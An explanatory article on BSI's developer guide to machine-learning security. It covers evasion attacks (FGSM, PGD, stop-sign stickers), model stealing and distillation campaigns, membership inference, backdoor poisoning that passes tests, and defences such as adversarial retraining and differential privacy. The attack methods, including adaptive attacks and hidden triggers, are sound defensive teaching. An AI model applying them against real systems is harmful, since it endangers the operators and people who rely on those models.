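# The BSI guide "AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell" on attacks against machine learning

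## What the guide is, whom it addresses and what it recommends first

*AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* is a guide of about a dozen pages from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI). It covers attacks on machine-learning systems and first defences against them. Version 1.0 is dated 9 March 2023, and BSI published it on 14 April. BSI wrote it for developers, meaning people who build or adapt such systems. They may know a good deal about machine learning without having thought about who might want to attack their systems.

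BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity authority. *Towards Secure AI Systems*, von Twickel's 2023 presentation to a European conference, describes its mission as shaping information security through prevention, detection and reaction "for government, business and society". BSI's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes attacks on AI systems from the use of AI to defend or attack computers. The guide covers only attacks on AI systems, so readers worried about malware written with a chatbot's help need a different BSI publication.

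BSI's stated aim in *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (2023) is to make developers aware of possible weaknesses in AI applications. It calls the guide a concise, descriptive account of the state of research, and says in the abstract that the guide does not claim to be complete and offers only "a first introduction to the topic". A developer who has read it should know what can go wrong and roughly what to look up next, but she will not know whether her own system is secure.

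### Some machine learning

Take a program that reads handwritten digits. A programmer could try to write down rules for what makes a seven a seven, and would soon regret it. In machine learning nobody writes the rules. The developer collects thousands of images, labels each with the right digit, and starts from a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. *Training* is the adjusting. The computer runs an image through the formula, compares the output with the label, and shifts each parameter a little in whichever direction makes the error smaller. It does this over and over. In symbols, write f(x; θ) for the output on image x with parameters θ, and L for a measure of how far an output lies from the correct label y. Training then looks for values of θ that make the average error over the n training images small:

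(1/n) · [L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

The model is the formula with its final parameters. Running it on new images is called *inference*, during which the parameters normally stay fixed.

The digit reader is a *classifier*, a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. It usually returns a confidence value for each class, such as 0.97 for "7", 0.02 for "1" and a total of 0.01 for the other eight digits. These values matter for security because they give an outsider more information than the predicted digit alone.

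Developers try to reduce a model's average error on the training images so that it will work well on new ones. But a model with enough parameters can reach a small training error by memorising the examples, including their quirks, which is called *overfitting*. Developers detect it by holding some labelled images back from training. A model that gets 100% right on the training images and 85% on the held-back ones has overfitted. Overfitting makes the model less accurate on new images, and it can also harm privacy. If a model's confidence values are much higher for images from its training set, anyone who can see those values has a clue to which images were used.

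Training a model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, so many developers use transfer learning, which means retraining part of somebody else's published *pre-trained model* on their own examples. This saves money, but it also carries over whatever the first trainer put into the model or failed to keep out.

How much an attacker can do depends heavily on their access to the model. An attacker with *white-box* access knows the parameters and can calculate how a small change in any pixel would affect the output, while one with *black-box* access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Anyone who downloads a published model has white-box access to it, and therefore to much of what other developers have built on top of it. Garraghan (2024) reviewed AI security advice for the British government in *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* and found that over 40% of published attacks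 on AI systems had used publicly available model information or data endpoints. This figure is based on only 23 reported vulnerabilities, of which fewer than 30% were actual security incidents and the rest were demonstrations.

The guide treats AI security separately because BSI holds that existing standards for conventional IT do not carry over directly to modern AI systems, whose structure is different. Engineers can design, test and interpret a conventional program directly. Von Twickel gives three reasons why this is harder with neural networks, the kind of model behind most image classifiers. The first is the number of possible inputs. An image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different forms, far more than any test set can cover. The second is that the network's inner workings are hard to interpret, and the third is that its behaviour depends on training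 data that may have come from anywhere. He concludes that security has to cover the system's whole life cycle, starting with data collection.

### Three families of attack

BSI sorts the attacks into three families. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong output. In an *information extraction attack*, the attacker tries to copy a trained model or learn something about its training data. In *poisoning and backdoor attacks*, the attacker manipulates the training so that the resulting model performs badly in general, or misbehaves only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in an input.

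BSI had already used this division in 2022, a year before the guide, in a longer technical study, *Security of AI-Systems*, where information extraction is called by its more common name, privacy attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, still uses evasion, poisoning and privacy as the headings for predictive systems such as classifiers, but it gives generative systems such as chatbots a separate scheme built around the supply chain and malicious prompts.

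For developers, it is useful to know when an attack happens, because checking inputs at inference does not protect against training data that somebody tampered with a year earlier. Anyone who downloads a pre-trained model also takes on the risks of a training stage that they never saw and usually cannot reconstruct.

### Ordinary security first

Before discussing individual attacks, BSI recommends general measures, most of them familiar to system administrators. *Hiding a tank in plain sight*, an article by the blogger Simon Frey based on the guide, lists network security, strict access control, regular security updates, firewalls, complete documentation of development and operation, and log files that operators can check for signs of an attack. Garraghan, too, cites the guide on controlling access to models and data and monitoring their use.

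The guide sensibly starts with conventional IT security, because a model is a file on a computer. An intruder who can copy the file does not need to reconstruct it from thousands of queries, and one who can write to the folder of training images can poison the model without much ingenuity. Garraghan complains that much of the literature treats AI security as separate from conventional software security, when AI is "still ultimately software and data operating within computer hardware".

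Ordinary security measures cannot stop every attack. Someone who carries out an evasion attack may be a paying customer with a valid password who sends an image of the permitted size through the proper channel, so a firewall would have no reason to block it. For this reason, von Twickel argues for combining several kinds of defence, and the basic measures include two that have more to do with the model itself.

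One of the guide's first recommendations is a risk assessment for the particular use. Von Twickel reports the same advice from BSI's paper on large language models, where it is "strongly recommended". The same classifier can be harmless in a photo album and dangerous in a car, so a list of attacks is of little use to a developer until she has considered who would attack her system and what they would gain.

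The other recommendation is to understand how a model decides before deploying it. Accuracy on held-back images measures how often the model is right, but not what in the image it responds to. One common technique produces a heat map, which colours the regions of an image that most influenced the decision. According to von Twickel, BSI's draft requirements for AI in vehicles include one that developers explain the model's decisions, so that testers can compare the trained model with what its designers intended. In a 2025 white paper, however, BSI pointed out problems with explanations that developers calculate after the fact, and doubted that such methods are reliable enough for official assessments. A heat map can still reveal a serious mistake, but one that shows no problem deserves less trust than it may have seemed to deserve in 2023.

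### A worked case

Suppose a developer at a small medical-software firm has 4,000 photographs of skin moles from two clinics, each labelled "benign" or "suspicious" by a dermatologist. These are too few to train a good classifier from scratch, so she downloads a network that somebody else trained on millions of everyday photographs and retrains its last layers on her mole photographs. Clinics will send pictures to the finished classifier over the internet and receive a verdict with a confidence value.

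She starts with the risks. Evasion looks unlikely, because patients have little reason to sabotage their own diagnosis, though somebody might alter a picture to support an insurance claim. Extraction worries her more. A competitor could open an account and try to copy the model, and anyone who could show that a person's photograph was in the training set would reveal that the person was a patient at one of the clinics. She also can't rule out poisoning, because she doesn't know who trained the downloaded network or on what data, and several people handled the mole pictures before she received them.

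She then takes the ordinary measures. She downloads the network from its original publisher and compares the file's checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the published one. She also checks the file format. Garraghan notes that model files in the widespread "pickle" format can carry code that runs on the user's machine, and mentions safer formats such as SafeTensors. Such an attack involves no machine learning, and a developer who had read only about adversarial images would miss it. Finally, she limits who may change the training pictures and gives each clinic its own account.

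Her documentation records the network's name, version and checksum, the origin and date of every batch of photographs, the training settings, and which pictures she held back. If a clinic later discovers that a batch was mislabelled, she can retrain the network without it. Her logs record the account, time and verdict for each query, so a clinic that normally sends forty pictures a day will stand out if it sends forty thousand one night. Logging the pictures too would help an investigation, but the log would then be a second store of patient data and would have to be protected accordingly.

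Before release, she draws heat maps for the held-back photographs. In many photographs of suspicious moles, the maps highlight a ruler at the edge. Dermatologists had placed rulers beside the moles that worried them, and the model had learned to rely on the rulers. Accuracy on the held-back photographs could not reveal this because they contain rulers too. Nobody had attacked the model, but someone who noticed the flaw could have exploited it. She crops out the rulers and retrains the model.

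BSI warns that defences against the specific attacks take computing time and can lower a model's accuracy, and it advises developers to weigh protection against the risk they expect. (Garraghan also cites the guide for the advice to consider security benefits and trade-offs when choosing a model.) Rounding the confidence values has almost no downside for the developer and gives anyone trying to copy the model less information. Hardening the model against doctored pictures is more difficult to justify. Suppose the clinics send in 400 melanomas a year, and the hardened model detects two percentage points fewer of them on ordinary photographs. It would then miss eight more cancers a year. To justify this, she would have to expect the hardening to prevent more than eight successful attacks a year that each hide a melanoma, which is hard to believe in her setting. For a face-recognition gate at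 a border, where people have a motive to fool the classifier, the same calculation could easily favour hardening.

The number of attacks a defence would prevent is hard to estimate. Across the reported attacks and proposed remedies that Garraghan reviewed, only 7% had involved any test of how well different countermeasures worked, and in 40% of cases the reports gave no recommendation. A developer who follows BSI's advice to weigh a defence's drawbacks against the risk can measure the loss of accuracy on pictures she has held back for testing, but she will often have to guess the benefit.

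## Evasion attacks and the traffic sign test

Researchers call the altered input in an evasion attack an *adversarial example*. In an *untargeted* attack any wrong answer will do, so it makes no difference whether a stop sign comes out as a yield sign or a no-parking sign. A *targeted* attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, which is usually harder. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* has a diagram in which a small disturbance of the pixels makes a classifier read a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit. (BSI now also uses the word "evasion" for malicious instructions hidden in text that a language model processes, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.)

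In a *digital* attack, the attacker changes the pixel values of an image. This is easy for anyone who uploads pictures to an online service, but hard when the pictures come straight from a camera inside a car. In a *physical* attack, the attacker changes the object that the camera photographs. The best-known case, which BSI cites on its consumer pages, is a 2018 study in which Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on stop signs. A blog at the university HdM Stuttgart describes how the classifier mistook the sign for a 45 speed limit. The attack still worked when the pattern's scale, rotation and position changed, which is necessary because a sign looks different from every point along the road.

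An attacker can also project a complete traffic sign onto a building or show one on an electronic billboard. BSI treats this as an attack on the sensors. Making the classifier more robust would not help, because it already classifies the sign correctly and only the context shows that the sign is fake.

### Finding the right pixels

The guide cites a method that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015, the *fast gradient sign method*:

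x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered one. The correct label is y, and θ stands for the model's parameters. J is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ J contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function reduces each number to +1, −1 or 0, and ε sets the size of the change. The attacker therefore brightens a pixel by ε where brightening raises the loss and darkens it by ε where darkening does. Training also uses a gradient of J, but with respect to the parameters instead of the pixels. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the second term instead of adding it.

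The guide's figure shows handwritten digits altered with ε = 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a fifth of the range, or 51 of 255 grey levels. A person can see that much noise but still reads the digits easily. According to *Hiding a tank in plain sight*, the model classified the original digits correctly with 100% confidence but misclassified the altered "2" and "1" with more than 60% confidence.

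A simple linear model shows why small changes have such a large effect. Suppose the model multiplies each of the 784 pixel values in a 28-by-28 image by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "seven". Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.01. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.2 in whichever direction lowers the score. One pixel contributes only 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 on average, but all of them push the same way:

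784 × 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 1.57

If the model turns a score s into a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), an image with a score of 0.8 starts out as a "seven" with 69% confidence and ends with 32%. Random noise of the same strength does far less, because its pushes mostly cancel. With weights all of size 0.01, it would typically move the score by 0.2 × 0.01 × √784, or about 0.06. A model can thus cope well with a grainy camera and still fail on an image that looks no worse to a person. (The calculation is a little generous to the attacker, who cannot make a black pixel any darker.)

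Larger images give the attacker more pixels to change. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values. If the weights were the same size, shifting each value by about 0.001, which is less than one grey level, would move the score just as far. Models for large images tend to have smaller weights, so the real advantage is smaller, but it helps explain why adversarial photographs can look untouched when adversarial digits look dirty.

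Because neural networks are not linear, the gradient describes them accurately only close to the original image, and a single large step can fail to cause a misclassification. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. It needs more computing time but is usually the stronger attack.

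### Attackers who cannot see the parameters

Both methods need the model's gradient, which requires white-box access. An attacker with only black-box access has to approximate the gradient. She can send the model many slightly different images and observe how the confidence values change, or she can train a substitute model for the same task, compute adversarial examples on it, and try them on the target. These examples often work on the target too, because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar patterns.

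Restricting access therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. In its 2022 study, BSI rates the risk as low if a single query is permitted, medium if the number is limited and high if it is unlimited. It also considers returning all the confidence values riskier than returning a coarser output. BSI warns that one-step and black-box attacks remain possible even with tight limits. An attacker with a good substitute model can test images on it and then send only one to the target.

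Transfer learning can let an attacker skip training a substitute model. The guide calls the published model the *teacher* and the retrained one the *student*, and BSI warns that attacks on a public teacher may also work on the student. The student often keeps the teacher's early layers, which convert an image into a list of features, and the developer retrains only the last layers. An attacker who downloads the same teacher can alter a picture of a harmless mole until those early layers produce nearly the same features as they do for a suspicious one. The retrained layers will then very probably classify the harmless mole as suspicious, however carefully the developer trained them.

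The developer at the medical-software firm could keep her retrained layers secret, but anyone who guessed which network she started from would know most of her model. Retraining more layers would make this teacher model less useful to an attacker, but it would take more than her 4,000 photographs. BSI similarly rates the risk as low for a locally trained model with a custom architecture, medium for a locally retrained public architecture and high for a publicly available model. A teacher model can also pass on a backdoor, which is a separate problem because someone has to plant it during training.

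### BSI's traffic sign audit

In June 2023, two months after BSI published the guide, von Twickel presented the results of a test on a traffic sign classifier. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, describes the test in full. The team, from BSI, the car-parts manufacturer ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, had drawn up 50 requirements for AI in vehicles. The test was meant to show whether an auditor could apply such requirements in practice.

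The test used a traffic sign assistant, which shows the driver the signs currently in force. The assistant was chosen from a comparison of ten driving functions, and was cheap to build and easy to attack. Its relevance to safety was rated as low, and more critical functions such as lane keeping were put off until the method was known to work.

"AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell" uses ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, trained on a public collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The training did not use *augmentation*, the common practice of adding altered copies of the pictures, such as darkened or rotated ones. The classifier was right on more than 99% of ordinary test pictures.

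One of the 50 requirements is that performance stay within an allowed worst-case error. The team set the pass mark at 90% accuracy and tested two worst cases. The classifier failed both. In the first, they used software to draw heavy rain over the pictures, and the classifier got 2,031 of 2,580 right (78.72%). In the second, they ran a PGD attack with a budget of ε = 0.3, and the classifier got 552 right (21.40%).

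The attack result supports the guide's central warning about evasion. Accuracy above 99% on ordinary pictures did not reveal that an attacker could make the same model misread nearly four signs in five. I think most engineers would agree that the rain result deserves as much attention from developers, because the classifier misread more than one sign in five without any attack.

Rain is probably also the easier problem to fix, because a developer can add rainy pictures to the training set. The team did not retrain and retest the classifier, so the audit measures only the weakness of an undefended model, and it is unknown how much a defence would have helped.

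The same classifier met two other requirements. Its training, test and evaluation pictures were properly separated, and heat maps for 60 pictures in each class showed that it based its decisions on the sign and not on the background, although changes to the sign can still fool such a model.

The 21.40% accuracy depends on the attack, and the pass mark depends on the system. The attack found real errors, but a stronger one might have found more and lowered the accuracy further, while a smaller budget would have left it higher. Alagarswamy and colleagues call their 90% pass mark an example and leave the real figure to experts on the particular system.

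The test covered only the classifier, which received single pictures with the sign already cut out. In a real system, a separate detector cuts out the sign, and it can make mistakes that this test could not reveal. A moving car also photographs each sign many times and may be able to check it against a map, and a driver can ignore a speed limit that makes no sense. The result therefore does not mean that a car would misread four signs in five. The attack was digital, so a real attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the classifier. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks the larger threat and say that testing against them matters more. They also want tests on real hardware and on industry systems.

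*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels for how concrete a threat is, from theoretical research with no particular application to a vulnerability that someone has exploited in practice. BSI's test falls between these extremes because it had a realistic application but did not take place on a road. BSI later evaluated 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in the automotive sector from February 2024 to March 2025. According to heise online's *BSI: "Digital attack surfaces in the automotive sector are rapidly expanding"*, 46 of the 59 reports that BSI could classify came from security analyses or research, and criminal exploitation was still rather rare. These figures cover vehicle IT in general, so they are weak evidence of how common attacks on AI components are.

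### The follow-up project

BSI followed the test with a second project, AIMobilityAudit. B2B Cyber Security reported that the project was meant to bring security checks for AI in automated driving closer to practical use. In 2023, von Twickel listed more specific plans: work on more complex systems, including industry-grade ones; a test of current defences; and a technical guideline for vehicle approval.

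A guideline followed in January 2025, when BSI submitted *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive* to the United Nations working party on automated and connected vehicles. The working party had AI in vehicles on its agenda in Geneva, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*. The guideline is probably a product of AIMobilityAudit, since the consultancy ADVISORI, in *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, describes that project's result in almost the same words, as a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria. ADVISORI adds that significant gaps remain in standards and in requirements that auditors can verify. Manufacturers can use such a process to develop a test, but it doesn't establish how well a defended classifier would do in one.

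### Retraining, redundancy and the adaptive attacker

*Hiding a tank in plain sight* gives two main defences from the guide, adversarial retraining and redundant models. In *adversarial retraining*, the developer attacks her own model, gives the altered images their correct labels and trains on them. In its thorough form she does this throughout training, and looks for parameters θ that make the following average small:

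(1/n) · [max L(f(x₁ + δ₁; θ), y₁) + … + max L(f(xₙ + δₙ; θ), yₙ)]

This is the ordinary training formula with a disturbance δ added to each image. "Max" means the largest error that any disturbance within the budget ε can cause. Nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD. With ten attack steps per image, each training step takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so a day's training takes about a week and a half. The retrained model often loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

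The blog concedes that attackers and defenders remain in a game of cat and mouse, which is closer to the truth than its claim that retraining makes the attack method useless. The Lamarr Institute's *Defense game* points out that adversarial inputs generated in a different way can overcome this defence. A model that has learned to withstand a shift of 0.2 in every pixel has not been trained on stickers, which change a few pixels completely. A model trained only on one-step attacks may learn to make its gradient uninformative, so that the fast gradient sign method fails but an attack that takes more steps succeeds.

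A developer can use *redundant models*, which have different architectures, and compare their outputs, since a disturbance that fools one should seldom fool the other. TNO's *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) similarly suggests having several models vote on the output, which it says could "potentially" prevent evasion. The developer has to train and run at least two models and decide what happens when they disagree. If two models each misread 1% of ordinary signs, and never the same ones, they will disagree on 2% of signs. A clinic can pass disputed cases to a doctor, but if a car simply ignores disputed signs, an attacker can make it miss a stop sign more easily, because fooling one of the two models is enough.

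Different architectures are also less independent than they look. Adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on similar data, which is why substitute models are useful to black-box attackers. An attacker who knows about both models can also add their losses together and follow the gradient of the sum to search for one image that fools both. This is an *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the defence. It may need a larger disturbance or more computing time, so the second model adds some protection, but a test in which the attacker knows of only one model will overstate how much.

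Before the guide appeared, BSI researchers Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) observed that adaptive attackers may be able to get around any single published defence. BSI was similarly cautious in its 2022 study. It concentrated on digital attacks and image models, covered only defences that existed at the time, and asked readers to keep reassessing its advice as new attacks appear.

Formal verification can prove that no disturbance within a given budget changes a model's answer, which would rule out any new attack on that model within that budget. The Lamarr Institute describes the proposed methods as practical only for shallow networks with one or two hidden layers, far smaller than ResNet-18. *Randomised smoothing* works on larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer, which gives a statistical guarantee against small disturbances but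 requires many extra calculations per image. In their 2025 taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues counted both methods among the more resilient defences, together with adversarial training. They noted that all three trade accuracy for robustness, and they considered building a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy an open problem.

A developer can check whether a defence is worth using by repeating BSI's audit on her own model before and after adding it. She should measure accuracy on ordinary images both times, keep the attack budget the same, and adapt the attack to the defence. If the hardened traffic sign classifier scored 70% against the original PGD attack and 30% against one adapted to the defence, she should compare the 30% with the pass mark.

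## Attacks that extract information or corrupt training

An evasion attack needs a wrong answer from the model. An information extraction attack can succeed even if every answer is right, because the attacker wants the model itself or the data behind it. BSI distinguishes four kinds:

| Attack | What the attacker has | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | Access to the model's answers | A working copy of the model |
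| Membership inference | Access, and one complete record | Whether the record was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | Access, and part of a person's record | The missing part, such as a diagnosis |
| Model inversion | Access, and the name of a class | What training data of that class typically look like |

### Copying a model through its answers

The linear digit reader used earlier to explain evasion also shows how much confidence values reveal. If the attacker sends a black image with a single white pixel, the score, which is the weighted total of the pixels, is simply that pixel's weight. A weight of 0.01 produces a confidence of 50.25%, and she can work backwards from there:

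ln(0.5025 / 0.4975) ≈ 0.01

After 784 such queries, one for each pixel, she has an exact copy. If the service rounds its confidence to whole percentages, nearly all of these queries return 50%, and she learns very little.

This is why BSI advises developers to return less detailed outputs. BSI's 2022 study suggests naming only the most likely classes, or smoothing the confidence values so that they lie closer together. Even with these measures, an attacker can still copy the model by sending it thousands of ordinary digits and training her own model on the answers, which is how people usually copy neural networks. The attacks in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) often matched or beat earlier ones that assumed a stronger attacker, so the earlier results probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

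Language models return text instead of class confidences, and developers copy them by *distillation*, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to its model Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

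According to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), Anthropic told two US senators about a later, larger campaign in which people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day. The mole classifier's developer would notice a clinic that sent forty thousand pictures in one night, but she would have to compare accounts with one another to detect a campaign spread this thinly. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and thousands of variations on one prompt.

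Anthropic has an interest in these accusations, since it competes with the companies and supports export controls against China. But three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have backed the accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported a defence close to BSI's advice. It restricted access to Claude's reasoning, the intermediate text the model produces before answering. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens (word fragments). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the reduction in harvested data at around 90 to 99%,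 on early evidence. These figures measure how much text the distillers collected, not how good a model they could still train on the final answers.

### Recognising a training record

Membership inference works best against an overfitted model. Suppose the model calls one mole suspicious with 99% confidence and a very similar one with 80%, because the first photograph was in the training set and the model has partly memorised it. One pair proves little, since some moles are easier to classify, but a consistent difference over many photographs is stronger evidence. If the model is more than 95% confident about 90 of 100 training photographs but only 40 of 100 new ones, an attacker who guesses "member" whenever confidence exceeds 95%, and "non-member" otherwise, is right about 90 members and 60 non-members, or 150 out of 200. If the model generalised well and the numbers were 62 and 58, the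 attacker would be right 104 times, hardly better than tossing a coin.

To find a good threshold, the attacker can train *shadow models*, which imitate the target, on her own data. She knows which records she trained them on, so she can observe how their confidence differs between those records and others. BSI calls this the most widespread approach and says it takes a lot of resources.

The success rate of 150 in 200 overstates how well the attack would work in practice, because half the photographs tested were from the training set. If the attacker tests 10,000 people of whom 100 were in the training set, she flags 90 members and 3,960 others, so only about 2% of the people she flags were in it. But a better attack compares the target model's confidence on each photograph with the shadow models' confidence on the same photograph. The attacker can then be nearly certain about a few unusual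 patients, even when the attack does badly on average.

The obvious defence against membership inference is to make the model generalise better, using the usual methods for reducing overfitting, such as more training data or *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Hiding the confidence values also helps, but doesn't fully prevent the attack. Suppose a model correctly classifies 100% of training records and 85% of other records. An attacker who sees only the predicted class can guess that every correctly classified record was in the training data. With equal numbers of training and other records, the attacker will be right 57.5% of the time.

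In attribute inference, the attacker already knows most of a record. Suppose a hospital's model predicts how long patients will stay, and she knows a former patient's age, ward and actual length of stay, but not whether he has diabetes. She submits the record twice, once with diabetes and once without, and picks the version whose predicted stay is closer to the actual one. Her guess may be good only because diabetics tend to stay longer, and then the method would work just as well on someone whose record the hospital never used for training. The attack leaks training data only to the extent that it works better on people in the training set.

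Model inversion recovers the typical features of a class. The attacker can start from a grey image and repeatedly change the pixels in whichever direction raises the model's confidence that the image shows a horse. This resembles an evasion attack, but there is no original image to stay close to. A figure in the guide shows a horse from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, beside an artificial one. Such an artificial picture shows features that the model associates with horses in general, and need not match any single photograph. This hardly matters for horses, but in a face recognition model each class is one person, so the features recovered are those of that person's face.

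The simplest way to protect sensitive data is to remove it before training. BSI's 2022 study calls this an absolute must, unless the model has to learn from that data.

### Differential privacy and its cheaper rival

Good generalisation makes a leak less likely but sets no limit to it. *Differential privacy* does. A randomised training procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

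Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one patient's photograph can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a patient was in the data can become at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, or 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 10, the limit is 99.995%, which is practically no protection. Advertising a product as differentially private therefore guarantees very little unless ε is stated.

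(BSI's 2022 study is unreliable on this point. It describes ε as the noise that the procedure adds, when ε is the bound, and a smaller ε takes more noise. It also lists k-anonymity as an implementation. That is an older technique, which makes each record in a table look like at least k − 1 others, and it gives no such guarantee.)

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is *DP-SGD*. At each step, the computer calculates a separate gradient for every record in a small batch, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients up and then adds random noise to the sum. Shortening the gradients keeps any one photograph from having a large influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. (Strictly, DP-SGD satisfies a slightly looser definition, which adds a tiny allowance to the bound.)

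The noise makes small data sets harder to learn from. BSI warns that a differentially private model may fail to learn from only a few samples, and 4,000 mole photographs is a small data set. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a face recognition system has ten photographs of the same person and ε is 1 for each photograph, the bound for the person is e^10, which is too large to be useful, as noted above. To protect the person, the developer would have to treat all ten photographs as one record. BSI also notes that differential privacy does not protect the model from theft. A competitor can copy a differentially private model's answers as easily as any other model's.

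The guide's bibliography also lists a paper on *dataset condensation*, a technique originally meant to save computing time. The developer replaces a large data set with a few synthetic examples, chosen so that a model trained on them is similar to one trained on the originals. Dong, Zhao and Lyu argued in *Privacy for Free* (2022) that this also protects the original records. For a simple class of models, they proved that one record among n has an influence of order m/n on a network trained on m synthetic examples, and they extended the argument to more complex models. With 4,000 photographs condensed into 40, m/n would be 1%. They also reported that condensed data resisted membership inference attacks. The paper won an award at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

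Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, found major flaws in the theory and experiments of "Privacy for Free". By their account, the paper gave no statistically significant evidence that dataset condensation protects privacy better than a naive baseline. Published results for DP-SGD already showed higher accuracy and a provably lower success rate for the attacker. A membership inference attack may fail only because it is weak, and a later paper on condensation, *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025), also warns against confusing resistance to such attacks with a formal guarantee.

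The rebuttal appeared half a year before the guide. A developer who looks up *Privacy for Free* because BSI lists it should read the rebuttal before relying on the paper. Listing a paper does not amount to recommending it, and condensation is not among the three main defences (less detailed outputs, better generalisation and differential privacy).

### How a backdoor gets past the tests

Poisoning begins before the model is trained. Its crudest form makes the model worse overall. *Hiding a tank in plain sight* describes a hypothetical website full of cat pictures captioned "robot", which would teach a model trained on web data to confuse the two. People soon notice such mistakes.

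A backdoor is much harder to notice. In the guide's example, the attacker adds a trigger to pictures of birds, labels them "cat" and mixes them into the training data. The blog describes the trigger as a white Y on a grey background. Real cats vary in colour, pose and background, but the trigger looks the same in every poisoned picture, so the trigger is the easiest clue for the model to learn. The trained model classifies ordinary birds correctly, but classifies a bird with the trigger as a cat.

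Suppose 500 of 50,000 training pictures carry the trigger. The developer tests the model on 10,000 pictures without the trigger, so the backdoor stays inactive and the model gets 95% right, as an unpoisoned model would. If she instead set aside her test pictures from the poisoned collection, about 100 of them would have both the trigger and the label "cat". The model would answer "cat", and she would count these successful attacks as correct answers. BSI uses a yellow post-it as the trigger on its pages about automated driving, and also warns there that testing hardly reveals the manipulation.

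A person who looked through the pictures might notice a bird labelled "cat". A *clean-label* attack is harder to notice because the attacker leaves the labels correct and alters the pictures imperceptibly.

### Keeping backdoors out, and getting rid of them

BSI's first recommendation is to use trusted sources. Its 2022 study rates the risk as low for well-established data sets, medium for data sets that developers create themselves and high for those of unknown origin. It says that nobody can realistically validate the enormous amounts of data that many developers scrape from the web. It is also hard to check whether a downloaded model can be trusted. The mole classifier's developer compared checksums to confirm that her file was the one the publisher released, but a dishonest publisher would supply a correct checksum for a backdoored model.

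Someone who has the training data can search it for unusual pictures or suspicious label counts. They can also run all the pictures labeled "cat" through the model and compare which neurons respond. The model classifies both real cats and birds with a trigger as cats, but different neurons respond to them, so the pictures may form two separate groups.

A developer who downloads a model often has no training data to search. She can retrain the model on clean data, but this may not remove the backdoor. Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors on them for training to correct. If she retrains only the last layers, as in the mole example, the earlier layers will still detect the trigger as before.

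*Pruning* removes neurons that may exist only to recognise the trigger. The developer runs clean pictures through the model and deletes the neurons that hardly ever respond. An attacker who expects this can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary pictures also use, so the developer would have to delete useful neurons to remove it. BSI mentions loss of performance as a side effect of pruning.

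An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses a picture and then tries to reconstruct it. If it has trained only on clean pictures, it should reconstruct an unfamiliar trigger badly, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction is treated as a warning. This method is better at detecting a white Y on a grey square than a pair of glasses, which the autoencoder has probably seen many times.

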